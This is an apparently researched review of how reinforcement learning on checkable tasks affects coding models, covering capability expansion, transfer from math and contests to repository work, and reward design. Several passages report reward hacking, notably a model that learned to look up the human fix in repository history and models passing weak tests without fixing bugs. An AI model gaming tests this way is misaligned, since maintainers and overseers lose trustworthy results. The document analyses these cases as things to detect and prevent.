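Here θ₀ and θ are the parameters before and after training, and f gives the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities. The KL divergence between the real model and the approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 for four models trained with reinforcement learning, and 12.7 and 17.9 for two trained with supervised fine-tuning. These were published models that differed in more than the training method, so the gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Even a nearly linear change can have large effects, since a few different choices can decide whether a long attempt succeeds.

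The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on all of a set of competition problems, only the easy ones or only the hard ones. They had first removed problems that the model still couldn't solve after an initial training run, so "hard" here means hard but learnable. After 512 steps, pass@128 was:

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
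| All | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training only on hard problems avoided most of the losses, but its gains over the base model were tiny (0.2 points on MATH-500 is one problem), and each result comes from one run. With a Llama model of similar size, training only on hard problems again did better than training on all problems, but still scored below the base model on two of the three benchmarks.

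When Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only training to 2,048 steps, pass@128 rose steadily on problems the base model had failed, but fell overall because the model was forgetting easier ones. Other studies disagree about the effect of long training. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that training first narrows what a model can solve and later expands it, whereas Chen, Zheng and colleagues found that gains peaked early and losses built up. Nguyen and colleagues' result suggests that gains and losses can grow together, so the effect of longer training depends on how many new problems the model can still learn to solve and how many it can forget.

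### Four testable conditions

| Condition | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | New solutions come from problems the model occasionally solves, and spread to slightly harder ones | Pass/fail rewards alone teach a model problems on which thousands of rollouts fail, with no easier problems in the mix |
| Prior exposure | Skills transfer to a new setting only if the model already knows the basic operations there | Strong transfer to a setting absent from pretraining |
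| Length of training | Once pass@1 on held-out problems levels off, more training on the same problems costs rare solutions | Pass@256 keeps rising long after pass@1 has stopped |
| Protection against forgetting | Anchoring to the base model, or skipping mastered problems, reduces losses | Protected and ordinary training lose equally many problems at the same pass@1 |

The prediction about difficulty has the broadest support, with evidence from word problems, mazes and the synthetic tasks in earlier studies. Evidence for the prediction about exposure comes mainly from language models with 100 million parameters. Evidence on length and protection comes from math models with three to seven billion parameters, and the digit classifier provides only an analogy.

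### What the conditions predict for software

None of these studies trained on repository tasks, so applying their results to software is an inference. A coding model has seen many examples of searching files, editing functions and reading test output, but it may never have seen the combination that a particular change requires. If software tasks are like the word problems in this respect, training should expand what the model can do on tasks it occasionally completes and on somewhat longer ones.

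The closest test used a search tool instead of code. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, 2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. Some questions required chained searches, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the original model couldn't and failed one that the original had solved. On math, which wasn't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the expansion is specific to chained searches, but the model also gained five and lost one on questions that needed two independent searches. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time, so the result is only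 suggestive.

Developers already select software tasks near the limit of what the model can solve. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes running the base model first and removing tasks that are too easy or too hard. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports ignoring code-repair tasks on which no rollout scored above 0.5, because those tasks made training less stable.

We can't yet tell from the published scores whether such training expands what models can do. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, average success on SWE-bench Verified, a set of repository tasks, rose by 2.4 points with one harness and 1.0 with another, while pass@4, the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, rose by 2.2 and 0.8. In *SWE-Master* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning led its fine-tuned starting point by 3.6 points with one attempt and by 0.6 when each could draw on eight rollouts. The smaller lead looks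 like sharpening, but four or eight attempts are too few to tell.

The exposure condition suggests a company's private framework would be harder to learn than a popular one. But the effect may be weaker than in the word problems, because a coding agent can read the framework's source code and documentation while it works.

Training may also make a model lose behavior that the tests never check. Suppose a base model working on the note-taking app occasionally asks whose edit to keep. If asking doesn't change whether the tests pass, the reward doesn't preserve the habit, and updates from other tasks could make it rarer. Researchers could check this by counting such questions in many rollouts before and after training.

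## From math and contest programming to work in real codebases

Whether training on math and contests helps with software work depends on what changes between the two. An issue in a repository (a bug report or a request for a change) differs from a contest problem in at least five respects:

| | Contest problem | Repository issue |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Designing an algorithm that meets time and memory limits | Finding what causes some behavior in an existing project and changing it |
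| Output | One complete program | Edits to existing files |
| Tools | Often none, sometimes running code | Searching, opening and editing files, running tests |
| Code to read | None | A whole project |
| Judge | Hidden tests of the program's output | Tests of new and existing behavior, and in practice a maintainer |

Math and contest programming differ in subject and output, but in both the model reads a short, complete problem statement and writes one answer for a program to check. Work in repositories differs from contest programming not only in subject and output but also in what the model reads, how it answers, and how its work is checked.

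A contest program starts from an empty file, so contest training never requires a model to search unfamiliar code, work out what else depends on a function, or decide what to leave alone. The tests don't check whether existing behavior still works, because there is no existing behavior. A contest problem also gives the exact input format and limits, while a bug report may leave out how to reproduce the bug. Training sets can be narrower than the contests themselves. For *AceReason-Nemotron*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) dropped problems with several valid outputs because their verifier could only compare a program's output with a fixed answer. Still, contests and software engineering both reward careful reading, correct code and attention to edge cases, so some transfer is plausible.

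### From math to short programs

Chen and colleagues ran one of the clearest tests of transfer from math to code. They took two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained them with GRPO on about 49,000 math problems, without any code. They then continued the training on 8,520 contest problems. Scores on one version of LiveCodeBench rose at both stages:

| Model size | Before | After math | After math and code |
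|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 37.6% | 44.4% | 51.8% |
| 14 billion parameters | 53.1% | 58.6% | 61.1% |

Math training provided almost half of the smaller model's gain and more than two-thirds of the larger one's, though it came first, when the easiest improvements were still available. It raised scores on every coding topic, especially mathematical ones such as combinatorics. Code training then raised scores further on topics that depend more on implementation, such as simulations, strings and graphs. After both stages, the smaller model solved 30 problems that its starting model had failed in all 64 attempts, but this doesn't show whether math training alone made any coding problem newly solvable.

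In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of the pretrained model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same math problems to test whether the training method matters. One learned from rewards for correct answers, and the other from correct solutions written by a larger model.

| Benchmark | Base model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
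| AIME 2024 (math) | 13.0% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6% | 57.7% | 55.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 65.4% | 68.6% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |

The two versions were almost equally good at math, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved at code. Huan and colleagues found a similar pattern among more than 20 released models and concluded that reinforcement learning transfers better. On IFEval, though, the reinforcement learning version gained less than a point over the base model while the fine-tuned version lost 27, so almost all of the gap between them comes from the fine-tuned version getting worse.

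Their summary measure, the transferability index, is less informative than the individual scores. It divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain on math, where a relative gain is the change in a score divided by the base model's score. Benchmarks with low starting scores therefore dominate the averages. ACPBench alone accounts for almost nine-tenths of the reinforcement-learning version's relative gain on the four non-math reasoning benchmarks. ACPBench is also why the fine-tuned version has a positive index on those benchmarks, even though it got worse at code.

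### Where the gains vanished

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested subjects further from math and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They compared 18 released models with their base models on 16 benchmarks covering math, code and knowledge-heavy subjects such as law, medicine and finance. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the areas a model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on math, code or both gained 11.1 points on math and 5.8 on code, but lost 0.3 on the knowledge-heavy tasks.

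Individual models varied widely around these averages. Of the five models trained only on code, two gained 25 and 30 points on code, while the other three lost about one point on average. The models also came from different developers, who used different data and methods.

Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own experiment, training the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in three separate runs, each on 40,000 problems from one area: math, code or knowledge-heavy tasks. Math training improved scores on both math and code, and transfer was stronger from math to code than from code to math. Both math and code training lowered scores on knowledge-heavy tasks. None of the three runs produced a statistically significant gain on the other two areas combined. When they repeated the math run with a Llama model, however, accuracy outside math rose by a statistically significant 1.4 points.

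Answer format may have affected some of the knowledge results. One base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scored 3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions whose answers are yes, no or maybe. Random guessing should score far higher, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

These studies consistently find evidence of transfer from math to code, but they tested only self-contained problems. None of the benchmarks required a model to change an existing codebase.

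### Contest ratings and software benchmarks

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives early evidence that contest and software scores rise together. It compared successive models on the contest site Codeforces and on two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and HackerRank Astra. Astra consists of 65 multi-file projects built with frameworks such as React and Django.

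| Model | Codeforces rating | Gain over previous model, Astra | Gain over previous model, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | – | – |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 10.0 points | 8.1 points |
| o1 | 1673 | 3.0 points | 8.6 points |
| o3 (early version) | 2724 | Not reported | 22.8 points |

OpenAI concluded that better reasoning carries over from contests to real software work. But the table shows only a correlation within one company's models, because OpenAI changed several things at once. It trained o1 to run code, whereas o1-preview had no training in running code or editing files. It also used far more computing power for o3 than for o1. It didn't disclose the training tasks, which may have included repository work. The steps to o1-preview and o1 also produced very different software gains on Astra, though each added more than 400 rating points.

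OpenAI had two models, o1 and o1-ioi, that could have come closer to isolating transfer. It trained o1-ioi for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, by continuing o1's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems. o1-ioi reached a Codeforces rating of 1807, compared with 1673 for o1. Comparing the two on SWE-bench Verified would have helped show what the extra contest training added, but OpenAI didn't report software results for o1-ioi, though it did for other models.

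### Measuring each stage of training

The closest available test of transfer from contests to repositories is in the work of Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*. They trained three models with 8 or 14 billion parameters through five stages of reinforcement learning, one kind of task at a time, and tested them after each stage. Averaged over the three models, the changes in percentage points were:

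| Stage, in order | LiveCodeBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | +10.3 | +3.2 |
| Following instructions | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Math | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Contest programming | +3.5 | +0.6 |
| Repairing repository code | −0.4 | +4.8 |

Contest training improved contest scores but raised repository scores by only 0.6 points, a change that random sampling alone could easily produce with four attempts at each of 500 tasks. Training directly on repairs raised repository scores eight times as much. Even the preference stage, which excluded math and contest problems, raised them more than contest training did.

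This experiment has limits as a test of transfer. Contest training was the fourth stage, so earlier stages may already have produced any general benefit. The models had also already practiced repository tasks, because their fine-tuning data included 127,000 examples of code repair. Wang and colleagues evaluated them with Agentless, a fixed pipeline in which the model picks the relevant files, writes a repair and then writes tests. The model doesn't decide when to search or what to run, so the result is weak evidence of transfer to a coding agent that works on its own.

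Later developers have not relied on contest training to teach repository work. *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, from 2026, still uses separate training stages for contest problems and for software tasks in which the model acts as an agent.

Contest results have since become a poor guide to what reinforcement learning on contests adds. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe a system that scored 535.4 out of 600 on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, above the best human score of 498.3. They specialized its model by fine-tuning it on another model's solutions, without any further reinforcement learning on contests. On a smaller model, fine-tuning raised the score on the 2025 problems from 21.7% to 46.7%, and reinforcement learning on contests then raised it to 48.5%.

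Feedback from the contest judge also helped a great deal. An earlier version of the large model averaged 304 points on the 2025 problems with one attempt at each. It reached 502 after five rounds. In each round, the system generated up to 200 programs per problem, submitted ten and used the official scores to guide the next round. A developer fixing a bug rarely has a judge to score each attempt. Ficek and colleagues tested only on contests and warn that their findings may not hold elsewhere.

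### From repository repairs to math

Transfer can also run in the opposite direction. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only on fixing reported bugs, then tested it on five other kinds of task. The model saw a bug report with the full text of the files that the human programmer had changed, plus some related files that needed no changes, and had to write a patch, meaning a set of edits. The reward was

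R = −1 if the edits are in the wrong format

R = similarity between the model's patch and the human programmer's patch, from 0 to 1, otherwise

A standard Python text-comparison tool computes the similarity between the model's patch and the human's, so nobody has to install or run the project. This made it practical to draw training tasks from a collection of about 11 million pull requests. But the tool gives a low reward to a correct fix that looks different from the human's and a high reward to a nearly identical patch with one fatal mistake. A stricter version that rewarded only exact matches worked less well, because the model almost never reproduced the human's patch exactly.

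For comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model on worked examples built from the same pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data. The scores on the other tasks were:

| Task | Original model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 79.9 | 73.2 |
| Using software libraries (two versions) | 28.4 and 29.1 | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 |
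| Predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 71.6 | 68.4 |
| Predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.5 | 75.1 |
| Math, strict answer format | 63.2 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Math, lenient answer format | 70.9 | 73.7 | 71.7 |
| General knowledge | 86.5 | 86.8 | 85.3 |

The library scores didn't change and the general-knowledge score barely did, though Wei and colleagues describe the results as improvement on all five kinds of task. The clearest gains were in predicting what programs do, but fine-tuning produced most of those gains too. In math, about three-quarters of the 10.5-point gain disappears under lenient grading, which also accepts answers in a box. The fine-tuned model's apparent loss in math disappears under lenient grading too.

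The repair stage in *Nemotron-Cascade* brought no such benefit to contest scores. Its models had already learned to reason at length, whereas the Llama model started as an ordinary chat model. Repair training may help with other tasks mainly when it is the model's first training in extended reasoning.

### General habits or better elicitation

One explanation for transfer is that training builds general habits, such as checking a result or going back after a mistake. Another is elicitation, where training gets a model to use knowledge it already had, for example by teaching it to finish its answer and put it in the expected form.

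The evidence for habits comes mostly from reading what models write. After repair training, the Llama model's outputs included doubts about its diagnosis of a bug, alternative ways to write a function and a math problem split into parts. OpenAI found that o3 often wrote a slow but simple program to check the output of its faster one. These habits could be useful in any codebase, but a few selected examples don't show that the habits caused the gains.

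Huan and colleagues measured the changes more systematically by checking where the base model would have ranked each token that a trained model chose. In one math answer, the ranking differed for 15 tokens after reinforcement learning, compared with 390 after fine-tuning. Across math problems, the words that reinforcement learning shifted included "But" and "So", which often mark a turn in an argument. The fine-tuned model also used "Wait" and "Alternatively" when asked for a resignation email, where they served no purpose. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning makes small, well-placed changes to a model's reasoning, but such changes could reflect either a new behavior or better use of one the base model already had.

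The evidence for elicitation is stronger. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right files and asked for a single repair, the original Llama model fixed 5.4% of the bugs and the model trained with reinforcement learning fixed 34.8%. But the original model formatted its edits correctly only 12.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% after training. Of the correctly formatted edits, 44% of the original model's fixed the bug, compared with 36% of the trained model's. The original model may have managed the format mostly on easier bugs, so training could still have improved its repairs. Even so, better formatting could explain most of the gain over the original model, though not the trained model's 5-point lead over the fine-tuned model, which used the correct format just as often.

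Elicitation could also plausibly explain why preference training raised LiveCodeBench scores by 10 points, even though the training included no contest problems. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to less rambling and repetition. They had found that small and medium-sized fine-tuned models left 15% to 20% of AIME answers unfinished at a limit of 32,000 tokens. Learning to finish within a length limit would help on any benchmark that has one.

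Gains from elicitation should shrink once a model knows the format and finishes its answers, which may be why contest training added so little in *Nemotron-Cascade*. Gains from a habit of checking should be larger when the model can choose to run the project's tests and act on the results, which it had little chance to do in the fixed pipeline.

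## Training on repository tasks and what carries across benchmarks

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, training on code repairs raised repository scores much more than contest training did. But a model trained this way may improve at software work in general, or only at tasks that resemble its training set. To find out which, researchers have to test the same model before and after training, under the same conditions, on several kinds of tasks.

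### Why scores of released models are not enough

The scores of successive commercial models can't replace such a comparison. Developers change the pretraining, later training data, tools and harness between releases, and any of these changes can raise a score.

Pretraining is easy to overlook because developers rarely publish figures about it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured as the logarithm of their perplexity on unseen code from OpenAI's own codebase. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a loss of 0.90 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 41%. The first model to get OpenAI groundbreaking results in mathematics had a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

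Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. So an OpenAI coding model from late 2026 probably starts from a much better base model than one from 2025, and would probably score higher even if the reinforcement learning had stayed the same.

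OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. The base models changed under either explanation.

The figures for older models are more favorable to reinforcement learning. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports numbers from Kaplan's article that set pretraining loss beside a capability index combining many benchmarks:

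| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are also the models whose contest and software scores rose together in OpenAI's earlier comparison. Better pretraining can't explain much of that rise, since the three models' losses are nearly equal. But the table doesn't separate reinforcement learning on checkable tasks from everything else that happens after pretraining, such as fine-tuning, practice with tools and longer reasoning.

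### One model before and after

Mehta and colleagues, whose study of 1,000 repository tasks came up earlier, provide the broadest before-and-after test. They work at Surge AI, which built the training tasks. They started with Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight coding model with a trillion parameters that Moonshot AI had already finished training, and trained only a small set of added parameters (a rank-32 adapter).

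Besides the repository tasks, the training set had 700 terminal tasks. In each of these, the model works in a command-line environment and has to produce a particular result, which a hidden program then checks. The model went through all 1,700 tasks about once, with eight rollouts per task, for a total of roughly 13,800 rollouts. That is about half as many as Xiaomi uses in a single training step.

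The reward gives partial credit, but only to rollouts that leave existing behavior intact:

R = 0 if any pass-to-pass test fails

R = (F₁ + F₂ + … + F_N) / N otherwise

Here N is the number of checks of the requested behavior, and each F is the result of one check, from 0 to 1. Terminal tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is simply the average. Suppose a task has 12 requested checks and 100 pass-to-pass tests, and four rollouts end as follows:

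| Requested checks passed | Existing tests | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 12 | All pass | 0.75 | +1.34 |
| 6 of 12 | All pass | 0.50 | +0.45 |
| 3 of 12 | All pass | 0.25 | −0.45 |
| 12 of 12 | One fails | 0 | −1.34 |

With a pass/fail reward, all four rollouts would get zero, so the group would provide no training signal. With this reward, training can rank them, and it pushes hardest against the rollout that built all the new features but broke one existing test. The model can't make up for damaging existing code by adding features.

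Partial credit doesn't necessarily encourage work that is nearly done, because the advantage depends on differences within the group, and small differences can count as much as large ones. If seven of eight rollouts pass 121 of 137 checks and the eighth passes all of them, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if the others had passed none. Mehta and colleagues didn't train a second model with a pass/fail reward or without the penalty for regressions, so we don't know how much this design contributed.

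### Results on six benchmarks

The gains ranged from 4.7 to 20 points:

| Benchmark | Difference from training | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (731 tasks) | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE (113) | Larger features | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89) | New harness | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
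| Terminal-Bench 3 (74) | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (66) | Harder tasks, open internet | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon (20) | Builds lasting hours, new harness | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

SWE-Bench Pro consists of issues that require changes to several files. DeepSWE tasks involve adding features to existing repositories, and the reference solutions add 668 lines on average. SWE-Marathon tasks involve building complete systems, such as a working copy of a product, and experts estimate that some would take a person up to 400 hours. The model went from completing 1 of the 20 SWE-Marathon tasks to completing 5.

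Three of the six intervals include zero, so those gains could individually be due to chance, but the six results are more convincing together. Terminal-Bench 4 is a corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3, so Mehta and colleagues counted only the newer version when they estimated an overall gain of 7.0 points, with an interval from 3.0 to 11.0. They also chose in advance which checkpoint to test, and four of the benchmarks came out after they had collected the training tasks.

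The "before" and "after" scores for each model didn't always come from the same setup. For DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, the "before" scores are public results from other organizations. In Mehta and colleagues' own run, the base model scored 26.5% on DeepSWE, which would make the gain 17 points instead of 12. They didn't run the base model on Terminal-Bench 2.1 themselves. On Terminal-Bench 3, they left out eight of the trained model's runs because the harness had failed. Counting those runs as failures lowers its score to 10.8%.

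A larger source of uncertainty is that there was only one training run. The intervals account for chance in which tasks each model solved, but not for how much the resulting model might vary if the same recipe were run again.

### How the base model fell short

In Mehta and colleagues' own run, the base model failed 83 DeepSWE tasks, but the median failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. To see what had changed, they read pairs of attempts at the same task, one from each model, and described four kinds of failure.

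Sometimes the base model missed a requirement. One task for the web framework FastAPI listed 20 requirements, and the eighteenth was a component with two methods for reading and resetting statistics. The base model wrote both functions but put them outside the component. Its code passed 121 of 137 tests, and the other 16 failed because the methods were not where the specification required them to be.

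The base model also tested too narrowly. Another task required default values to work in both named and anonymous functions. The base model's solution handled only anonymous functions, and its tests covered only those. The trained model first tested the named-function example from the specification, then several other forms.

In other cases the base model removed something it was supposed to keep. One task was to stop a website's pages from shifting as they loaded, without changing their visible elements. The base model deleted two components and judged this harmless in its final review. The trained model first noted what had to remain and kept both components.

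The fourth problem was checking work against a bad assumption. On a task that needed a two-dimensional equation solver, the base model treated the problem as one-dimensional and built its reference data on the same assumption, so its tests couldn't expose the mistake. The trained model chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check. On a SWE-Marathon task, the trained model had to write a decompressor without any compressed files to test it on, so it wrote a compressor first.

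### Did the model learn to finish its work?

The examples fit Mehta and colleagues' view that training improved how the model finishes its work more than it added to the model's knowledge. The training set had no tasks about equation solvers or compressors, so the model must have already had that knowledge. The trained model also took fewer steps, with a median of 98 on DeepSWE, down from 150, so its success didn't come just from working longer.

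They also cite their own group's finding that training another model on office work, with no software tasks, raised its SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. Better habits could explain that gain, which is hard to attribute to knowledge of code.

The paired attempts are weaker evidence than they look, because Mehta and colleagues concentrated on tasks that the base model had failed and the trained model had passed. If an unchanged model attempted DeepSWE twice, with a 30% chance of success on every task, it would fail about 24 of the 113 tasks the first time and pass them the second. In each of those pairs, the first attempt would contain a mistake that the second avoided, though the model had learned nothing. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which would make the number smaller, but the problem would remain.

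A fairer check would also include tasks that only the base model solved, and would count each kind of mistake across all attempts by both models. Mehta and colleagues report that 84% of the base model's failed DeepSWE attempts kept every pass-to-pass test working, but they give no matching figure for the trained model. Still, avoiding regressions can't be the whole explanation, because only about 13 of the base model's failed attempts broke any of those tests, while the trained model solved 19 more tasks.

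With only one attempt per task, the scores also can't show whether training sharpened the base model's existing abilities or expanded them. The base model's score of 0 out of 66 on Terminal-Bench 4 is compatible with an average success rate of about 4%. A model with that rate on every task would solve about 93% of them at least once in 64 attempts.

### Better recipes and better data

Mehta and colleagues used one recipe and one set of tasks. Snowflake, a data software company, varied both with its training system, Arctic-SWE, and found that a model's gain from repository training can depend heavily on details of the training software.

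Its researchers first trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B repeatedly on 160 repository tasks that it had solved at least once in four attempts. In principle, any sound recipe should teach the model to solve nearly all of them. With two public recipes adapted to this setup, the model reached a success rate of about 70% and then lost much of what it had gained.

One fault was that the harness often let the model recover from malformed commands, so if the attempt later succeeded, training rewarded the bad command too. Snowflake fixed this by ending such attempts with zero reward, which raised the plateau in the success rate to 74.5%. Checking the model's raw output, before other software could repair it, raised the plateau to about 80%. The remaining fixes dealt with mismatches between the program that generated rollouts and the one that updated the model, and with rollouts that went stale while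 waiting for a processor. The success rate then reached about 96% and stayed there.

A poor result from reinforcement learning may therefore reflect a faulty setup more than a limit of the method. Some of the forgetting in other studies could have similar causes, though most of those studies trained on math with simpler systems.

Snowflake then trained on larger sets of tasks. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro scores for the best checkpoints were:

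| Model and training data | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, before training | 47.4% | 25.0% |
| 4 billion, original tasks | 62.0% | 38.3% |
| 4 billion, curated tasks | 65.0% | 38.3% |
| 9 billion parameters, before training | 56.2% | 31.9% |
| 9 billion, curated tasks | 65.7% | 39.6% |

The training recipe produced most of the smaller model's gain. Curated data added three points on SWE-bench Verified and none on SWE-bench Pro. These are peak scores, so they somewhat overstate the model's performance, whereas Mehta and colleagues chose their checkpoint before testing.

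Better data had a clearer effect in experiments where only the data differed. Snowflake had found that nearly a third of the tasks it audited accepted a wrong fix. It trained one model on 7,500 tasks that passed the audit and another on 7,500 that didn't. The first model scored 1.3 to 7.5 points higher at all five checkpoints. In another comparison, both models trained on the same tasks, but an AI agent had strengthened the tests for one of them. By step 250, the model trained with the stronger tests solved 29% of its training tasks on every attempt, compared with 41% for the other model, yet it did better on held-out tasks. Part of the other model's higher training rate came from passing the original tests without fixing the bug.

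Training can also teach a model shortcuts that raise its benchmark score. Repositories often include their full history, where a model can look up the human programmer's fix. In one run where Snowflake left the history in place, the share of rollouts in which the model searched it rose from about 5% to 99% within 200 steps. Snowflake now removes the history and blocks the network in both training and testing. Without such precautions, part of a model's gain after training could come from learning where to find the answers.

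Longer training on the curated tasks hurt the smaller model, whose Verified score fell from a peak of 65.0% to 55.6% by step 450. The training reward hardly changed, because the system had retired tasks the model had mastered and kept counting them as solved. When Snowflake retested those tasks, the smaller model's average reward had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85 between steps 350 and 500, while the larger model's had barely changed. Snowflake suspects that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep solving old tasks while learning the hardest new ones.

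### When every attempt fails

Partial credit helps with hard tasks only if some failed attempts are better than others. *Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the attempts by guiding the model. The model first tries a task on its own, and unit tests check the result. It then tries again with guidance, such as a general plan or feedback on its mistakes, and training uses the rewards from these guided attempts.

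This training raised the SWE-bench Verified score of Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct from 9.4% to 22.4%. A separate reward model, trained on the same data and used at test time, added another 5.4 points, bringing the score to 27.8%.

Guidance contains information that the model may not have been able to find by itself, as do the teacher's solutions in Cai and colleagues' curriculum. The gain therefore shows that reinforcement learning can use such hints, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can discover from test results alone. Mehta and colleagues' model had no hints, but it started out far stronger and needed them less.

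### How far the gains reach

Most of the measured gains are on tasks much like the training tasks. Da and colleagues tested on repository issues with unit tests, the same kind of task their model was trained on. Snowflake's two benchmarks contain different repositories, and SWE-Bench Pro has harder issues, but Snowflake used the same simple harness throughout. Mehta and colleagues also kept the training format when they tested on SWE-Bench Pro. Their gain there was the smallest of their six, though the base model already scored 60% on it.

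Their other results come from benchmarks that differ more from the training setup. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 keep the same harness, but DeepSWE requires larger features, and the Terminal-Bench versions add harder tasks in fields such as science and hardware. Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses the Terminus 2 harness, which gives the model different tools and prompts from those in training. Despite the borrowed baseline, the 14.6-point gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the best evidence that what the model learned doesn't depend on one harness.

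*CodeMidas* (2026) describes a system in which an AI agent turns existing functions into training tasks, starting from source code alone. Each task has a description, a working environment and a verifier. The system produced 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases in 23 programming languages. Training on them improved results in repairing issues, building whole programs, translating code and working in a terminal.

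As training went on, the *CodeMidas* agents explored codebases more and checked their work in more varied ways. Attempts in which they wrote their own checks succeeded more often. These patterns support the idea that training builds general habits, and they don't depend on a few selected pairs of attempts. But the checks may not have caused the successes, since tasks that are easy to check may also be easier to solve.

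The evidence on longer jobs is weaker. It comes from SWE-Marathon, where the harness and the length of the work both differed from training, and the total gain was four tasks. Each task is also a single build, so the score doesn't reflect how hard the code would be to change later.

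## Passing tests and writing code that maintainers accept

Mehta et al. and Snowflake both measured the effect of training on code repositories with tests. A patch passes when it satisfies the tests that score it, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* requires only this to count an issue as resolved. A patch is correct when it does what was requested in every situation the request covers and breaks nothing else. It is acceptable when the project's maintainers would merge it into the main version of their code.

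For a patch, passing tests, being correct and being accepted by maintainers often go together, but none guarantees another. A correct patch can fail a test that expects a particular error message, and maintainers sometimes merge patches with bugs.

One of the training tasks that Snowflake examined comes from Amaranth, a Python toolkit for designing digital circuits. Python 3.11 had renamed a class from EnumMeta to EnumType, and a two-sentence issue asked for the same change in Amaranth. This one-line patch passes all 20 of the task's tests:

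EnumType = EnumMeta

The tests check only that a program can import something called EnumType, and the patch adds that name as an alias for the old class without renaming it. Error messages could still show the old name, so the patch isn't correct, and a maintainer who had asked for a rename would have little reason to merge it. A correct patch would rename the class, perhaps keeping the old name as an alias so that existing programs still run. Even then, a maintainer might reject the patch if it left the old name throughout the documentation.

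### What rewarding tests does to everything else

Wen and colleagues' formula for how a reward for right answers affects reasoning also works for any feature of a patch, such as whether it reuses the project's existing code. Let s be the share of rollouts that have the feature, α the chance that a patch with the feature passes the tests, and β the chance that a patch without it passes. In a large group, the average advantage of the rollouts with the feature is

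(1 − s)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α equals β, the reward doesn't push the feature in either direction. Clear documentation is a likely example, since tests rarely depend on it.

If α is greater than β, the feature becomes more common even though nobody rewarded it directly. This could explain why the *CodeMidas* agents checked their work in more varied ways as training went on, since attempts with such checks succeeded more often.

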